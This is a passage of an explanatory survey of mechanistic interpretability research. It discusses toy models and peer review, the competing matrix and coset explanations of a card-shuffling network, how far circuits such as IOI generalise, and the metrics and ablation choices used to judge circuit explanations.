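Nanda mentions no objection to the model's size in his account of the review. His choice of problem may have helped. He wrote that, half by accident, he had picked a puzzle that people cared about for reasons unrelated to interpretability, in a network that was unusually easy to interpret. A reviewer with no interest in circuits could still value an explanation of grokking. A toy study of something nobody found puzzling would lack this advantage, so the paper's success is weak evidence about how reviewers treat toy models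 in general.

He also estimated that the ICLR submission accounted for some of the paper's effect in drawing people to the field, but probably less than half. A popular Twitter thread did far more to make people aware of the work, while the conference made it easier to cite and seem more legitimate.

### Do toy results carry over to language models?

The obvious objection is that an explanation of a tiny network may not apply to a language model. One researcher who works on small networks complains of hearing this repeatedly when presenting results. Reviewers may have raised it more often about toy studies that ICLR rejected than about the successful ones discussed here.

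The objection is strong because results don't always carry over even between toy networks. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained the same small network 50 times on a task about rearranging five objects, changing only the random seed. The networks differed in which mathematical building blocks they learned and how many. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that networks may share a general approach but differ in their specific circuits, so studying one network is not enough to understand the others.

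Small changes to the task also cause trouble. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that other kinds of modular arithmetic are hard to analyze exactly, because not every operation has a known formula like the one for addition. The study needed new progress measures, and a different one worked well for addition than for multiplication.

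Defenders of toy models have three main replies. One is that researchers can test explanations of toy models much more thoroughly. They can run all 12,769 sums through the addition network, whereas nobody can test a language model on every possible sentence. But running every input shows only what the network outputs, and two explanations can predict the same outputs while differing on how the network produces them.

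Another reply is that these papers claim only that such algorithms exist. Nanda thinks the grokking paper mattered mainly because it proved that researchers can recover an unexpected algorithm from a trained network. One clear example is enough to prove that, but it doesn't show how often networks learn such tidy algorithms. The addition network had a single task with an exact mathematical solution, and strong weight decay favoured simple solutions. A language model has to learn a huge number of things at once, few of which have exact solutions.

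The researcher who complained about the objection compares toy networks to laboratory mice. Many treatments that work in mice fail in people, but mice make controlled experiments possible. This is a good defence of doing the research, but it also implies that any particular result may not carry over to real models. A circuit found in a toy model still needs a separate test in a language model, just as a drug that works in mice still needs human trials.

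The third reply is that toy models are a good place to test interpretability methods. If a method gives the wrong answer in a simple network, there is little reason to trust it in a complicated one. A method that passes may still fail on a larger model, so toy models are more useful for exposing bad methods than for proving good ones. For example, a dispute over one toy problem exposed a weakness in a common kind of evidence.

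### Two explanations of the same network

The network receives two shuffles of five cards and has to output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other. There are 120 ways to rearrange five cards, and combining any two always gives one of those 120. Mathematicians call a set of operations that combine like this, and that can all be undone, a group. Addition modulo 113 is another example, so the card problem is a natural extension of the grokking paper.

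The network has one hidden layer of 128 neurons. Each neuron adds a number for the first shuffle to a number for the second, then applies a ReLU, which keeps the total if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise.

Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network works with matrices, or grids of numbers:

1. It turns each shuffle into a matrix, chosen so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined shuffle.
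2. It multiplies the two matrices.
3. For each candidate answer, it multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes the candidate, then adds up the numbers on the diagonal.

If the candidate is right, undoing it puts every card back where it started, and the diagonal total is as large as possible. In the simplest version, with five-by-five matrices, this total is the number of cards that return to their original slots, so the right answer scores 5 and an answer with two cards swapped scores 3. The network in their main experiment used a four-by-four version, which gives totals one lower, along with a single number that records whether a shuffle involves an odd or even number of swaps.

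These matrices appeared throughout the network. The two types accounted for nearly all the variation in how it encoded its inputs, and the predicted diagonal totals explained 84.8% of the variation in its output scores. Removing the part of the hidden layer that matched the four-by-four matrix product raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, worse than guessing at random. Similar patterns appeared in seven groups and two types of network. The same account covers the addition network, where the matrices are rotations of a circle.

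Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same setup and came to a different conclusion. They proposed that each neuron helps determine something simple about the cards, such as whether the card that starts in slot 5 ends up in slot 1. The first shuffle sends that card to some slot, and the second shuffle moves the card in some slot to slot 1. If those two slots are the same, the card that started in slot 5 ends up in slot 1.

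A neuron can check this by adding two numbers:

| Slot | First shuffle sends the card here | Second shuffle moves the card here to slot 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 4 |
| 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | −2 |
| 5 | 4 | −4 |

If both shuffles involve slot 2, the total is −2 + 2 = 0, and the neuron does not fire. If the first sends the card to slot 4 and the second takes the card from slot 2, the total is 4 and the neuron fires, so the card cannot be in slot 1. Some mismatches give a negative total, which the ReLU turns into zero, so the network needs other neurons with the signs reversed to detect them. There are 25 such questions, one for each combination of starting and final slot, and together the answers identify the shuffle.

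The shuffles that send a particular card to a particular slot form a set called a coset. Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on five cards and 100 on six, and found that more than 99% of neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than across all shuffles. When they removed the neurons without this pattern from the five-card networks, accuracy did not change in 126 of the 128.

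Stander and colleagues then tested their explanation by altering the circuit. They expected that reversing the sign of the numbers for one shuffle would stop matching slots from cancelling out, and accuracy fell to zero when they did this. They expected no harm from reversing the signs for both shuffles, and accuracy stayed at 100%. Next, they replaced the ReLU with a rule that makes negative totals positive, so that a single neuron would detect every mismatch. Accuracy stayed perfect and the loss fell, which they argued did not follow from the matrix explanation. They also found no sign that the network multiplied matrices, apart from the single number that marks a shuffle as odd or even.

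### How a third paper reconciled them

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both papers described real structure. The four-by-four matrices move five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space onto one another, much as a shuffle moves five cards. For each shuffle, a neuron's input depends on the position of one of these points. The point can be in only five places, so the input takes at most five values, which is the coset pattern. The matrices determine where the points move, so they are visible in the weights too.

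This also explained a result that Chughtai and colleagues could not explain in the first paper. The five-card problem has two different sets of four-by-four matrices, and the networks learned one much more often than the other. Wu and colleagues showed that a full circuit needs a neuron for every pair of points. The set learned more often moves five points, so it needs 25 neurons, while the other moves at least ten, so it needs at least 100.

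To test the explanations, Wu and colleagues turned them into proofs of the network's accuracy. Anyone can find the exact accuracy by trying all 14,400 pairs of shuffles, but a good explanation should offer a shortcut. Their program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, and calculates how far the right answer leads in it. It then calculates the most that the real network's scores could differ from the ideal ones. If the lead is larger than that difference, the real network must get the answer right. The authors ran this on 100 networks:

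| Explanation used | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None (try every pair) | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Cosets | 0% | not given |
| Moving points | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The guarantee averaged 50.4%, but it was close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for the rest. When the authors inspected the failures, they found that many of those networks did not follow the coset explanation, and they claim to understand only about half of the networks. A guarantee of 0% does not disprove the explanation, though, since the authors may have been too pessimistic when they turned it into a proof.

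### Why both papers could pass review

The main observations in both earlier papers were sound, as Wu and colleagues found the matrix pattern and the coset pattern in every network they examined. The error in each paper was to treat its pattern as the whole algorithm, which is much harder for a reviewer to spot than a faulty measurement.

The two explanations also predict very similar outputs. For five cards, the diagonal total depends on how many cards the candidate puts in the right slots, and the candidate's score in the coset explanation also rises with that number. Checking the network's answers, however thoroughly, could not show which explanation was right.

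Reviewers of the first paper had no rival explanation to compare with its own, but they could have questioned the multiplication step. The paper showed explicitly how ReLUs could multiply matrices that are single numbers, the simplest case, but not how they could multiply larger ones. In the neurons that handled the four-by-four matrices, the product accounted for 11.3% of the variation, compared with 76.7% for the two separate inputs. Removing the product ruined the network's performance, so the product clearly mattered, but the paper did not show how the network computed it.

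Reviewers of the second paper could read both explanations, since Stander and colleagues spent a whole section on the disagreement. The experiments looked convincing because the network broke, or kept working, exactly as predicted. But Wu and colleagues later ran the same experiments on a network that the coset explanation could not fit, and the results pointed in the same direction. Passing the tests therefore supported the explanation less than it seemed to, though failing them could have ruled it out. A reviewer could have discovered this only by asking for the same tests on a network that the explanation did not fit.

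The papers' claims of completeness are easier to fault. Chughtai and colleagues wrote in their abstract that they could "completely characterize" the circuits that networks learn on this task, and Stander and colleagues wrote in theirs that they "completely reverse engineer" the networks, but neither explanation was complete. Reviewers could have asked for more modest wording without finding the points in four-dimensional space themselves.

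### A proposal for continuous reviewing

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, use this dispute to argue that peer review is not enough. They propose three additions:

- A public platform would collect replications, criticisms, negative results and partial findings that don't fit into papers. Researchers could comment and revise at any time.
- The community would turn lessons from the platform into guidelines for experiments, which could also help reviewers who are new to the field.
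- An auditing system would record which experiments, assumptions and earlier claims each claim depends on.

The first idea addresses the problem that useful criticism of interpretability papers is often scattered across forums, chat servers and private messages, where reviewers may never see it. A record of dependencies could also warn readers when a later result undermines a claim that other papers rely on.

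However, the dispute is a weaker argument for the proposal than Lan and colleagues suggest. They write that differences in experimental method made the two explanations impossible to compare, but Stander and colleagues deliberately used the same setup as the first paper and discussed its evidence point by point. Researchers also resolved most of the disagreement through ordinary papers. The first preprint appeared in February 2023, the challenge in December 2023 and the reconciliation in October 2024. A platform might have shortened those 20 months, but somebody would still have had to discover the missing structure.

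Following the sample guidelines would not have revealed the problem either. One is to support claims with interventions such as ablation, which both papers did. Another is to test on all the data or a random sample, and Stander and colleagues tested every possible pair. A third, which comes closest, is to run the method on a baseline where it should fail. But the examples given are random models and scrambled labels, while the test that revealed the problem used a trained network that worked differently.

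Lan and colleagues warn that a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and say that nobody should trust the auditing system until people have tested and refined it in practice. They also concede that the platform would be less useful without active participation. Getting researchers to participate may be the hardest problem, because checking someone else's circuit can take months and a comment on a platform would probably do less for a researcher's career than a paper at ICML.

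They also move quickly from a dispute about a network with 128 neurons to the danger of relying on interpretability in medicine and finance. That step is open to the same objection as the toy studies. Checking an explanation should be harder in a large model, where nobody can try every input. But the card-shuffling dispute can't show how often published explanations of large models are wrong.

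## Does a circuit found in one small model hold for other prompts and models?

The general steps of a circuit often carry over to new prompts and other models, but the particular heads that perform them often change. A reviewer who objects that a study covers one task in one small model may be asking whether the circuit holds for other wordings of the task, other tasks, other training runs (or other moments in the same run), or larger or different models. Each question calls for a different experiment, and some require far more resources than others.

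In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) write that a common criticism of circuits is that they are task-specific and so can't help anyone understand a model at a higher level. In the worst case, they write, a model handles every task differently, and having a circuit for each task would leave researchers no better off than having the full model.

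### What would make two circuits the same?

Trott (2025) argues in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that researchers can't test whether a circuit generalises until they say what it would mean for another model to have the same circuit. The paper appeared at a NeurIPS 2025 workshop, not at the main conference.

In the blog post *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott (2025) imagines reviewing a study which reports that heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of Pythia-14m, a very small language model, track which adjectives belong to which noun. Taken literally, this finding can't carry over to any other model. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect a copy of Pythia-14m trained from different random starting weights to use the same two heads. As a reviewer, Trott would ask what broader claim, if any,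 the authors expect to hold elsewhere.

He proposes five ways in which circuits in two models might correspond:

| Correspondence | What the two models would share |
|---|---|
| Functional | Components that do the same job |
| Positional | Components at a similar depth, such as the middle layers |
| Developmental | Components that appear at a similar point in training |
| Relational | Components that connect to other components in similar ways |
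| Configurational | Components whose weights form similar patterns |

Induction heads, which also appear in the IOI circuit, correspond across many models in the first four ways. Trott thinks two circuits need only share a function to count as the same, and that the other kinds of correspondence add confidence.

The scheme lets authors say exactly what they expect to generalise, but a component's function can be hard to define. In GPT-2 small, the negative name movers lower the score of "Mary", the right answer. Merullo and colleagues found a similar head in GPT-2 medium, but it lowers the score of "John", the wrong answer, and contributes more to the right answer than any other head. The two models share a component if its function is to lower the score of whichever name it attends to, but not if its function is to lower the score of the right answer.

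### Other wordings of the task

A test on new prompts is the easiest of the four requests to justify, because researchers who have isolated a circuit can run it on other sentences with the code they already have. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) did this for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Like Wang and colleagues, who tested an extra mention of "Mary", they chose prompts that repeat both names, with "Mary" appearing two or three times and "John" twice. The three-step procedure should fail on such prompts.

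They measured faithfulness as a ratio, dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's, so a perfect match scores 1:

| Prompt | Circuit's score ÷ model's score | Connections shared with the original circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Standard IOI | 0.895 | – |
| "Mary" appears twice | 1.285 | 92% |
| "Mary" appears three times | 2.586 | 85% |

The circuit still preferred "Mary" on the new prompts, but its preference was 2.586 times as strong as the whole model's, so it was no longer a faithful account of the model. Nainani and colleagues traced the excess to the way researchers isolate the circuit. Ablation removes the relevant heads' activity at the extra mentions of "Mary", so the isolated circuit loses the signal that "Mary" has repeated but keeps the matching signal for "John". The two signals therefore don't compete in the circuit as they do in the full model.

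When Nainani and colleagues traced circuits for the new prompts from scratch, they found all the original heads again, with some additional connections. The set of heads therefore generalised well, but the simple explanation of what they do failed on prompts only slightly different from the originals. Reporting only that the same heads reappear would miss this failure.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied how circuits vary between prompts in five newer models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They used 1,000 examples of each of six tasks, including IOI, addition and multiple-choice science questions. For each example, they used a fast automated method to select the 10% of components that mattered most. They defined a task's circuit as the components selected for at least half of its examples. At the median, this circuit included 88.6% of the components selected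 for a single example.

The result reversed when they used individual neurons inside the MLPs as the units, with a figure of 3.9%. A circuit made of whole heads and MLPs can therefore look stable across prompts even though the neurons inside it differ almost completely.

Replacing symbols with ordinary sentences is a bigger change of wording. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) tests this by selecting heads using symbolic prompts, then intervening on the same heads in natural-language prompts. The heads still had an effect, which supports partial reuse. But both versions ended in a yes-or-no answer, so the shared heads may have handled the answering and not the reasoning before it.

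### Other tasks

A reviewer can fairly ask about other tasks when authors claim to have found a general building block. This is a larger request because someone has to trace a second circuit, which few authors do. Mondorf, Wold and Plank note in *Circuit Compositions* that most studies find circuits for individual tasks without investigating how similar circuits relate to each other.

Merullo and colleagues compared IOI with a task called Colored Objects. After one solved example, the model reads that there is "a blue pencil, a black necklace, and a yellow lighter" on a table and must name the pencil's colour. GPT-2 small does badly at this, so they used GPT-2 medium for both tasks and first had to reproduce the IOI circuit there. They found every type of component the original paper described.

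Path patching then showed that 25 of the 32 most important heads across the two circuits (78%) appeared in both. Of the other seven, three S-inhibition heads and a negative mover mattered only for IOI, and three heads mattered only for Colored Objects. Those last three collect information about which object the question concerns and direct the mover heads to the colour to copy, whereas S-inhibition heads direct them away from the name to avoid.

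GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three colours on the table, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. Merullo and colleagues noticed that the S-inhibition heads were active on this task but spread their attention over all the colours, so they gave no useful signal. They forced these three heads and the negative mover to attend to the two wrong colours:

| Heads redirected to the wrong colours | Accuracy |
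|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover only | 78.1% |
| S-inhibition heads only | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The intervention is good evidence about the circuit, but it isn't a practical way to improve the model because the researchers had to know which colours were wrong. The gain from the negative mover is unsurprising because that head lowers the score of whatever it attends to. The S-inhibition heads have little direct effect on the output, so most of their gain has to pass through other heads. After the intervention, the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, as we would expect from the IOI circuit.

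Merullo and colleagues picked Colored Objects because its strategy already seemed similar to IOI's, so the 78% figure doesn't estimate how much tasks share in general. They also traced the circuit for completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Three of its 18 components were in the IOI circuit, and four were in the Colored Objects circuit. The circuit for naming capital cities had 16 components, and four of them were in both.

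Li and Subramani's results make overlap figures harder to interpret. Ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit did. With a second automated method, the gap was 5.4 points. Most of the circuits shared the same MLPs, which the models apparently needed for every task.

They also found that a circuit's components depended more on the method than on the task. Circuits that one method found for two different tasks shared 56% of their combined components on average, while circuits that the two methods found for the same task shared 23%. A paper that reports a large overlap between tasks therefore needs a comparison with unrelated tasks, and a reviewer would be right to ask for one. Merullo and colleagues' conclusion is fairly well supported because they had such comparisons, counted attention heads but not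 MLPs in their main result, and tested the shared part with an intervention.

### Other training runs and checkpoints

Chughtai and colleagues trained toy networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and the networks learned different circuits. For a pretrained model, a reviewer might ask whether the circuit is specific to one training run, or whether it would remain after further training.

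Authors can test whether a circuit holds in other models only if the developer has released the necessary models, and most developers release just one finished version. Pythia is an exception. It is a family of open models in several sizes, with copies saved throughout training, called checkpoints. Some sizes also come in several versions trained from different random starting weights.

Trott used nine such versions of each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. He looked for previous-token heads, one of the simplest classes in the IOI circuit, by measuring how much each head attended to the token just before the current one. In all four sizes, these heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. Their development curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between versions of the same size and 0.95 between sizes.

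The heads' locations were less consistent. In the smallest model, which has six layers, the strongest heads formed in layer 3 in some versions and layer 4 in others. The correlations are also weaker evidence than they sound, since any two curves that start low and rise steeply at about the same time will correlate strongly. Trott measured only where heads attend, so he could not show that they have the same function in every version. He presents the study as an easy first case, where researchers should at least be able to find generality if it is a realistic goal.

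In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (NeurIPS 2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues followed whole circuits through training in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They studied four tasks: IOI, choosing a later year, matching a verb to its subject, and matching a pronoun to a name. At each of 154 checkpoints, they used an automated method to score every connection in the model and looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

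The heads that perform a task emerged at about the same time as the model's ability to do it. For IOI, name mover heads appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens in models of different sizes. Individual heads later weakened or stopped playing their roles, but other heads took over and performance held steady. After analyzing IOI more closely, Tigges and colleagues concluded that the algorithm stays the same even as its components change.

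This result favors papers that describe an algorithm over those that mainly list heads, because further training can make the list out of date. However, most of the evidence on algorithms comes from IOI, and the authors hope to see the result confirmed for more complex circuits. Li and Subramani also found less stability in OLMo-2-1B, another open model with public checkpoints. The share of components that recurred from one example to the next peaked within the first 32 billion tokens and then declined for the rest of training.

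### Larger and different models

Tigges and colleagues found similar IOI algorithms in models of very different sizes, although larger models used more components. They also found that copy-suppression heads, which lower the scores of words that have already appeared, work against the right answer in GPT-2 small but help in the Pythia family. The negative mover in GPT-2 medium also helps.

The study used tasks simple enough for small models, and every model except the smallest ended training with about the same performance. The result therefore supports the claim that larger models do easy tasks in much the same way as small ones, but it can't show how large models do things that small ones can't do at all. The study measured performance in models of up to 12 billion parameters, but finding circuits in the two largest would have taken too much computation.

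Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the strongest direct effect on the output in IOI and in Colored Objects. The tasks shared five of these heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Yet five of the ten IOI heads in GPT-2 XL behaved as mover or negative mover heads on both tasks. Merullo and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways to do the same computation, so two tasks are less likely to use exactly the same heads.

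Some evidence also comes from a different model family. In *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, Lan, Torr and Barez report that GPT-2 small and the much larger Llama-2-7B both contain a key sub-circuit for continuing sequences such as numerals, number words and months.

The largest model in these studies is CodeLlama-13B, about 100 times the size of GPT-2 small. It appears in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, a NeurIPS 2024 method paper by Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues. The method gives every connection a number between 0 (removed) and 1 (kept). Training then pushes as many of these numbers as possible to 0 while keeping the circuit's output close to the full model's. Removed connections carry activity from an altered prompt, as in activation patching.

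Bhaskar and colleagues first tested the method on GPT-2 small, using IOI and other standard tasks. For CodeLlama-13B, they used a new task, evaluating expressions such as "((not not True) and False) or True". They found one circuit for prompts that give an instruction and another for prompts that give solved examples. Each circuit matched the model's performance using about 0.04% of the model's 3.88 million connections. The smaller circuit shared 62.7% of its connections with the larger one, and each worked well on the other's prompts.

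This shows that the method works on a much larger model, and that one circuit in that model can still work when the prompt style changes. It does not test whether findings from GPT-2 small hold in CodeLlama, since the tasks are different. The circuit is also hard to understand, because 0.04% of 3.88 million connections is still about 1,550. The authors could interpret only parts of it, such as a pair of heads that seem to compute "a and b", and they say that even this interpretation needs further tests.

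The newest tests have the same limitation. Li and Subramani studied five models far larger than GPT-2 small, and ablating the components they found for IOI clearly damaged performance on the task. They showed that automated methods can find important components in newer models, but they did not replicate Wang and colleagues' explanation because they did not check whether those components follow the steps it describes.

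### Did reviewers ask for the extra experiments?

Authors have clearly responded to the generality objection, but it is much harder to show that a particular review prompted them. The paper by Merullo and colleagues answers the objection directly, and ICLR 2024 made it a spotlight, a distinction above an ordinary poster, so such an answer can evidently do well. The authors do not attribute the criticism to a reviewer, and in their acknowledgements they thank colleagues and members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team for feedback. They moved to a larger model because GPT-2 small could not do their second task.

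In one appendix, Merullo and colleagues say that they did not trace the full circuit for any task besides the main two, and that preliminary work on their comparison tasks, choosing a later year and naming capitals, found "virtually no overlap" with IOI. In another, they trace circuits for both comparison tasks and find modest overlap. They probably wrote the fuller analysis later and forgot to update the earlier text. A reviewer could have asked for that analysis, but they could also have added it unprompted.

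The two versions of the Tigges paper are similarly ambiguous. In an abstract for an ICML 2024 workshop, Tigges and colleagues wrote that algorithms and types of components "can replicate" across model sizes. In the full paper, they made the stronger claim that these "tend to replicate", but added that circuit size grows with model size and can fluctuate considerably during training. A reviewer might have wanted those caveats but is unlikely to have asked for the stronger claim. Bhaskar and colleagues had their own obvious reason to include a 13-billion-parameter model, since scale is one of the main advantages of the method they were presenting.

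### When is "try a bigger model" a fair request?

The answer depends on what the authors claim:

| Claim | Would a larger model test it? |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 small uses these heads for this task | No, but more prompts would |
| Language models do this task in these steps | Yes, and so would another model of similar size |
| This method can find circuits in large models | Yes, and little else would |
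| Larger models gain an ability because of this mechanism | Yes, because the small model lacks the ability |

If a claim is only about GPT-2 small, finding a different circuit in a larger model would not make it false. A reviewer may still think the claim too minor to publish, but that is a judgment about its significance rather than its accuracy. Trott accepts that generality would not be a concern if interpretability were about describing individual models, but he doubts that most researchers see their work this way, since many hope to find circuits common to many models.

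When a paper makes claims about "language models" in general, reviewers can reasonably ask for evidence from a second model. Authors can either provide it or narrow their wording, which takes almost no work. ICLR's chairs took roughly this approach with the IOI paper when they asked its authors to justify their claims or tone them down.

If the concern is that a result is specific to GPT-2 small, a model of similar size from another family or training run is a cleaner test than a larger model, because it doesn't also change the scale. Such a comparison can reveal differences like those between copy-suppression heads in Pythia and GPT-2 small.

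A reviewer who wants a second circuit explained as thoroughly as the first is asking for a different paper. Automated methods have made the components much easier to find, but the CodeLlama study shows that a researcher can have the whole circuit and still understand only a few parts of it. A reviewer can instead ask for a smaller check, like the one Merullo and colleagues ran on GPT-2 Large and XL. They patched only the direct connections from heads to the output and reported the results in a short appendix, whether or not they were favorable.

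## Which numbers can show that a circuit explanation is right?

No single number can show that a circuit explanation is right. Most scores measure how well a circuit reproduces the model's output, and a circuit can do that even if the explanation of how it works is wrong or incomplete. Several scores together are more informative, as long as the authors report how they ablated the rest of the model and what a poor circuit would have scored.

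### Three tests on four components

Wang and colleagues tested the IOI circuit for faithfulness, completeness and minimality. These tests are easier to compare on an invented model with four components. A copier adds 3 points to the logit difference. A backup also adds 3 points, but only when the copier is missing. A booster adds 1 point, and a bystander does nothing.

F is the average logit difference when the researcher ablates everything outside a given set of components. The full model M therefore scores 4. For a circuit C, the three measures are:

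- **Faithfulness gap:** |F(M) − F(C)|
- **Completeness gap:** |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|, using the set K of circuit components that makes the gap largest
- **Minimality score of a component v:** |F(C without K) − F(C without K and v)|, using the set K of other circuit components that makes the score largest

In a good circuit, both gaps are small and every component has a clearly positive minimality score.

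| Circuit | Faithfulness gap | Largest completeness gap | Lowest minimality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Copier, booster | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Copier, backup, booster | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All four components | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The copier and booster match the model exactly. But if the researcher removes the copier from both the circuit and the model, the circuit drops to 1 while the model stays at 4, because the copier's backup takes over in the model. The completeness gap of 3 shows that the circuit is missing this backup.

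The third circuit includes the backup. Removing the backup lowers the score from 4 to 1 if the researcher has already removed the copier, but removing the backup alone changes nothing. The minimality test therefore lets the researcher remove other components first, so that a component like the backup isn't mistaken for an unnecessary one.

The whole model is always perfectly faithful and complete, so a good faithfulness score is weak evidence unless the circuit is much smaller than the model. The bystander's minimality score of 0 shows that the last circuit is too large.

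A researcher can try every set K when a circuit has four components, but the IOI circuit has 26 heads, which gives about 67 million sets. A small completeness gap in a real study therefore means only that the authors did not find a set that exposes a problem.

### How an average can hide large errors

Reviewer jy1a was right to worry about averages, as these invented scores show:

| Sentence | Full model | Circuit X | Circuit Y |
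|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Average | 4 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Circuit's average ÷ model's average | – | 100% | 87.5% |
| Mean absolute error | – | 3 | 0.5 |

Circuit X is off by 3 points on every sentence, but its errors cancel out, so its average is perfect. Circuit Y follows the model closely but looks worse on the usual score. The mean absolute error, which averages the size of the errors regardless of direction, correctly ranks Y above X.

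The mean absolute error is also hard to interpret without a baseline. Guessing 4 for every sentence would give a mean absolute error of 1.5, half that of Circuit X. A circuit that can't beat this guess explains nothing about why the model scores some sentences higher than others, though it may still explain the average.

Another option is to calculate a percentage for each sentence and then average them. For Circuit X this gives 159% instead of 100%, mostly because of the fourth sentence, where the circuit scores 4 and the model scores 1. If the model had scored 0.01 there, that sentence alone would count as 40,000%. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) reports such outliers for the IOI circuit, with some sentences in the tens of thousands of percent. Averaging the percentages also gave a substantially higher overall score than comparing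 the averages, which was the method used in the original IOI paper.

### Why 93.7% recovered can be a poor result

Researchers often measure a circuit by its loss, which is lower when the model gives the right next word a higher probability. They then report how much of the model's advantage over a very poor predictor the circuit keeps:

share recovered = (random loss − circuit loss) ÷ (random loss − model loss)

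Suppose random guessing has a loss of 10, the full model 2.1 and the circuit 2.6. The circuit then recovers (10 − 2.6) ÷ (10 − 2.1) = 7.4 ÷ 7.9, or 93.7%, of the full model's improvement over random guessing.

That figure can overstate how much of the model's ability the circuit keeps, because a predictor can improve a great deal on random guessing just by learning which words are common. The last half point of improvement is much harder to gain, and a far smaller model might also have a loss of 2.6. In that case, the circuit has lost the larger model's entire advantage over the smaller one. If the researcher used the smaller model's loss as the zero point, the same circuit would recover 0%.

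The probabilities lead to a similar conclusion. A loss of 2.1 corresponds to a typical probability of about 12% for the right word (e⁻²·¹), and a loss of 2.6 to about 7%. Authors can avoid most of this problem by reporting the raw losses next to the percentage, along with the loss of a smaller model. If a reviewer asks for these numbers, adding them takes very little work.

### Causal scrubbing

A high score can also come from parts of the model that behave differently from the explanation. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes a stricter test, which works roughly as follows:

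1. The researcher writes the explanation as a series of steps and matches each step to part of the model.
2. For each part, the researcher works out which other inputs should be interchangeable with the current one if the explanation is right.
3. The researcher replaces the part's activity with its activity on one of those inputs, chosen at random. Parts that should not matter get their activity from unrelated inputs.
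4. If the model's performance drops, the explanation has missed something.

For example, suppose a researcher claims that a component only detects whether a number is even. When the input is 4, replacing the component's activity with its activity on 8 should then leave the model's performance unchanged. Similarly, if a previous-token head only records that the previous word was "John", replacing its activity with its activity from any other sentence with "John" in that position should also leave performance unchanged.

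Alexandre Variengien, one of the IOI paper's authors, later applied the method to the circuit:

| Test of the IOI circuit | Share of logit difference kept | Standard deviation between sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness test in the paper | 87% | – |
| Scrubbing, with MLPs free to act on every path | 50% | 57 points |
| Scrubbing, with only direct connections between the circuit's heads | 22% | 64 points |

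The 22% figure comes from a stricter hypothesis than the paper's. Variengien and his coauthors treated the MLPs as black boxes and made no claim about them, so the fairer comparison is between 87% and 50%, which is still a big drop.

The scores also vary greatly. If those in the strictest test followed a bell curve, the scrubbed model would give the wrong name a higher probability than the right one on roughly a third of sentences. Variengien used 100 examples, enough to measure the average reasonably well, but he did not know why the scores varied so much. He suspected that different names trigger different structures in the model.

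Variengien gave two reasons for the lower scores. Replacing activity with activity from another sentence does more damage here than replacing it with an average, and causal scrubbing tests paths through the model instead of whole heads. In the original test, a name mover could still receive correct information from an induction head through a path the explanation did not mention. He concluded that the explanation was worse than the faithfulness score suggested, but not so bad that he strongly doubted the paper's claims. He thought the circuit was probably one of the best small sets of paths for describing the behaviour, but that many other paths also mattered and had no short description.

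Reviewers can't always ask for this test. Miller and colleagues note that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so a full version is often impractical.

### How much the ablation method matters

In a paper at COLM, a conference on language modelling, Miller and colleagues tested whether a circuit's faithfulness scores depend on how researchers ablate the rest of the model. They identified six choices, including whether to ablate heads or connections, what to replace their activity with, and whether to treat each word position separately. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made all the same choices.

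They then varied the test of the IOI circuit:

| Change to the original test | Effect on the faithfulness score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Substantially higher |
| Use activity from one altered sentence instead of an average | Lower |
| Ablate at every word position instead of specific ones | Lower |
| Average over more altered sentences | Higher |

Some combinations scored above 100% and others below 0%, compared with the published 87%. A score above 100% is also a failure, because the circuit overshoots the model. The version closest to the paper's hypothesis, which ablated connections at specific positions, had a median score well over 100%.

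The circuit even scored higher on sentences that mention "John" first, like the running example, than on those that mention "Mary" first. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern for all four of the circuits it tested from those that an automated method found in GPT-2.

The ablation method partly determines what the circuit has to compute, so these differences are more than measurement noise. If a researcher sets the activity outside the circuit to zero, the circuit must compute both that a name comes next and which name it is. If the researcher instead replaces that activity with its average over similar sentences, the average still carries the information that a name comes next, and the circuit only has to select the name. Both tests are reasonable, but they require different circuits.

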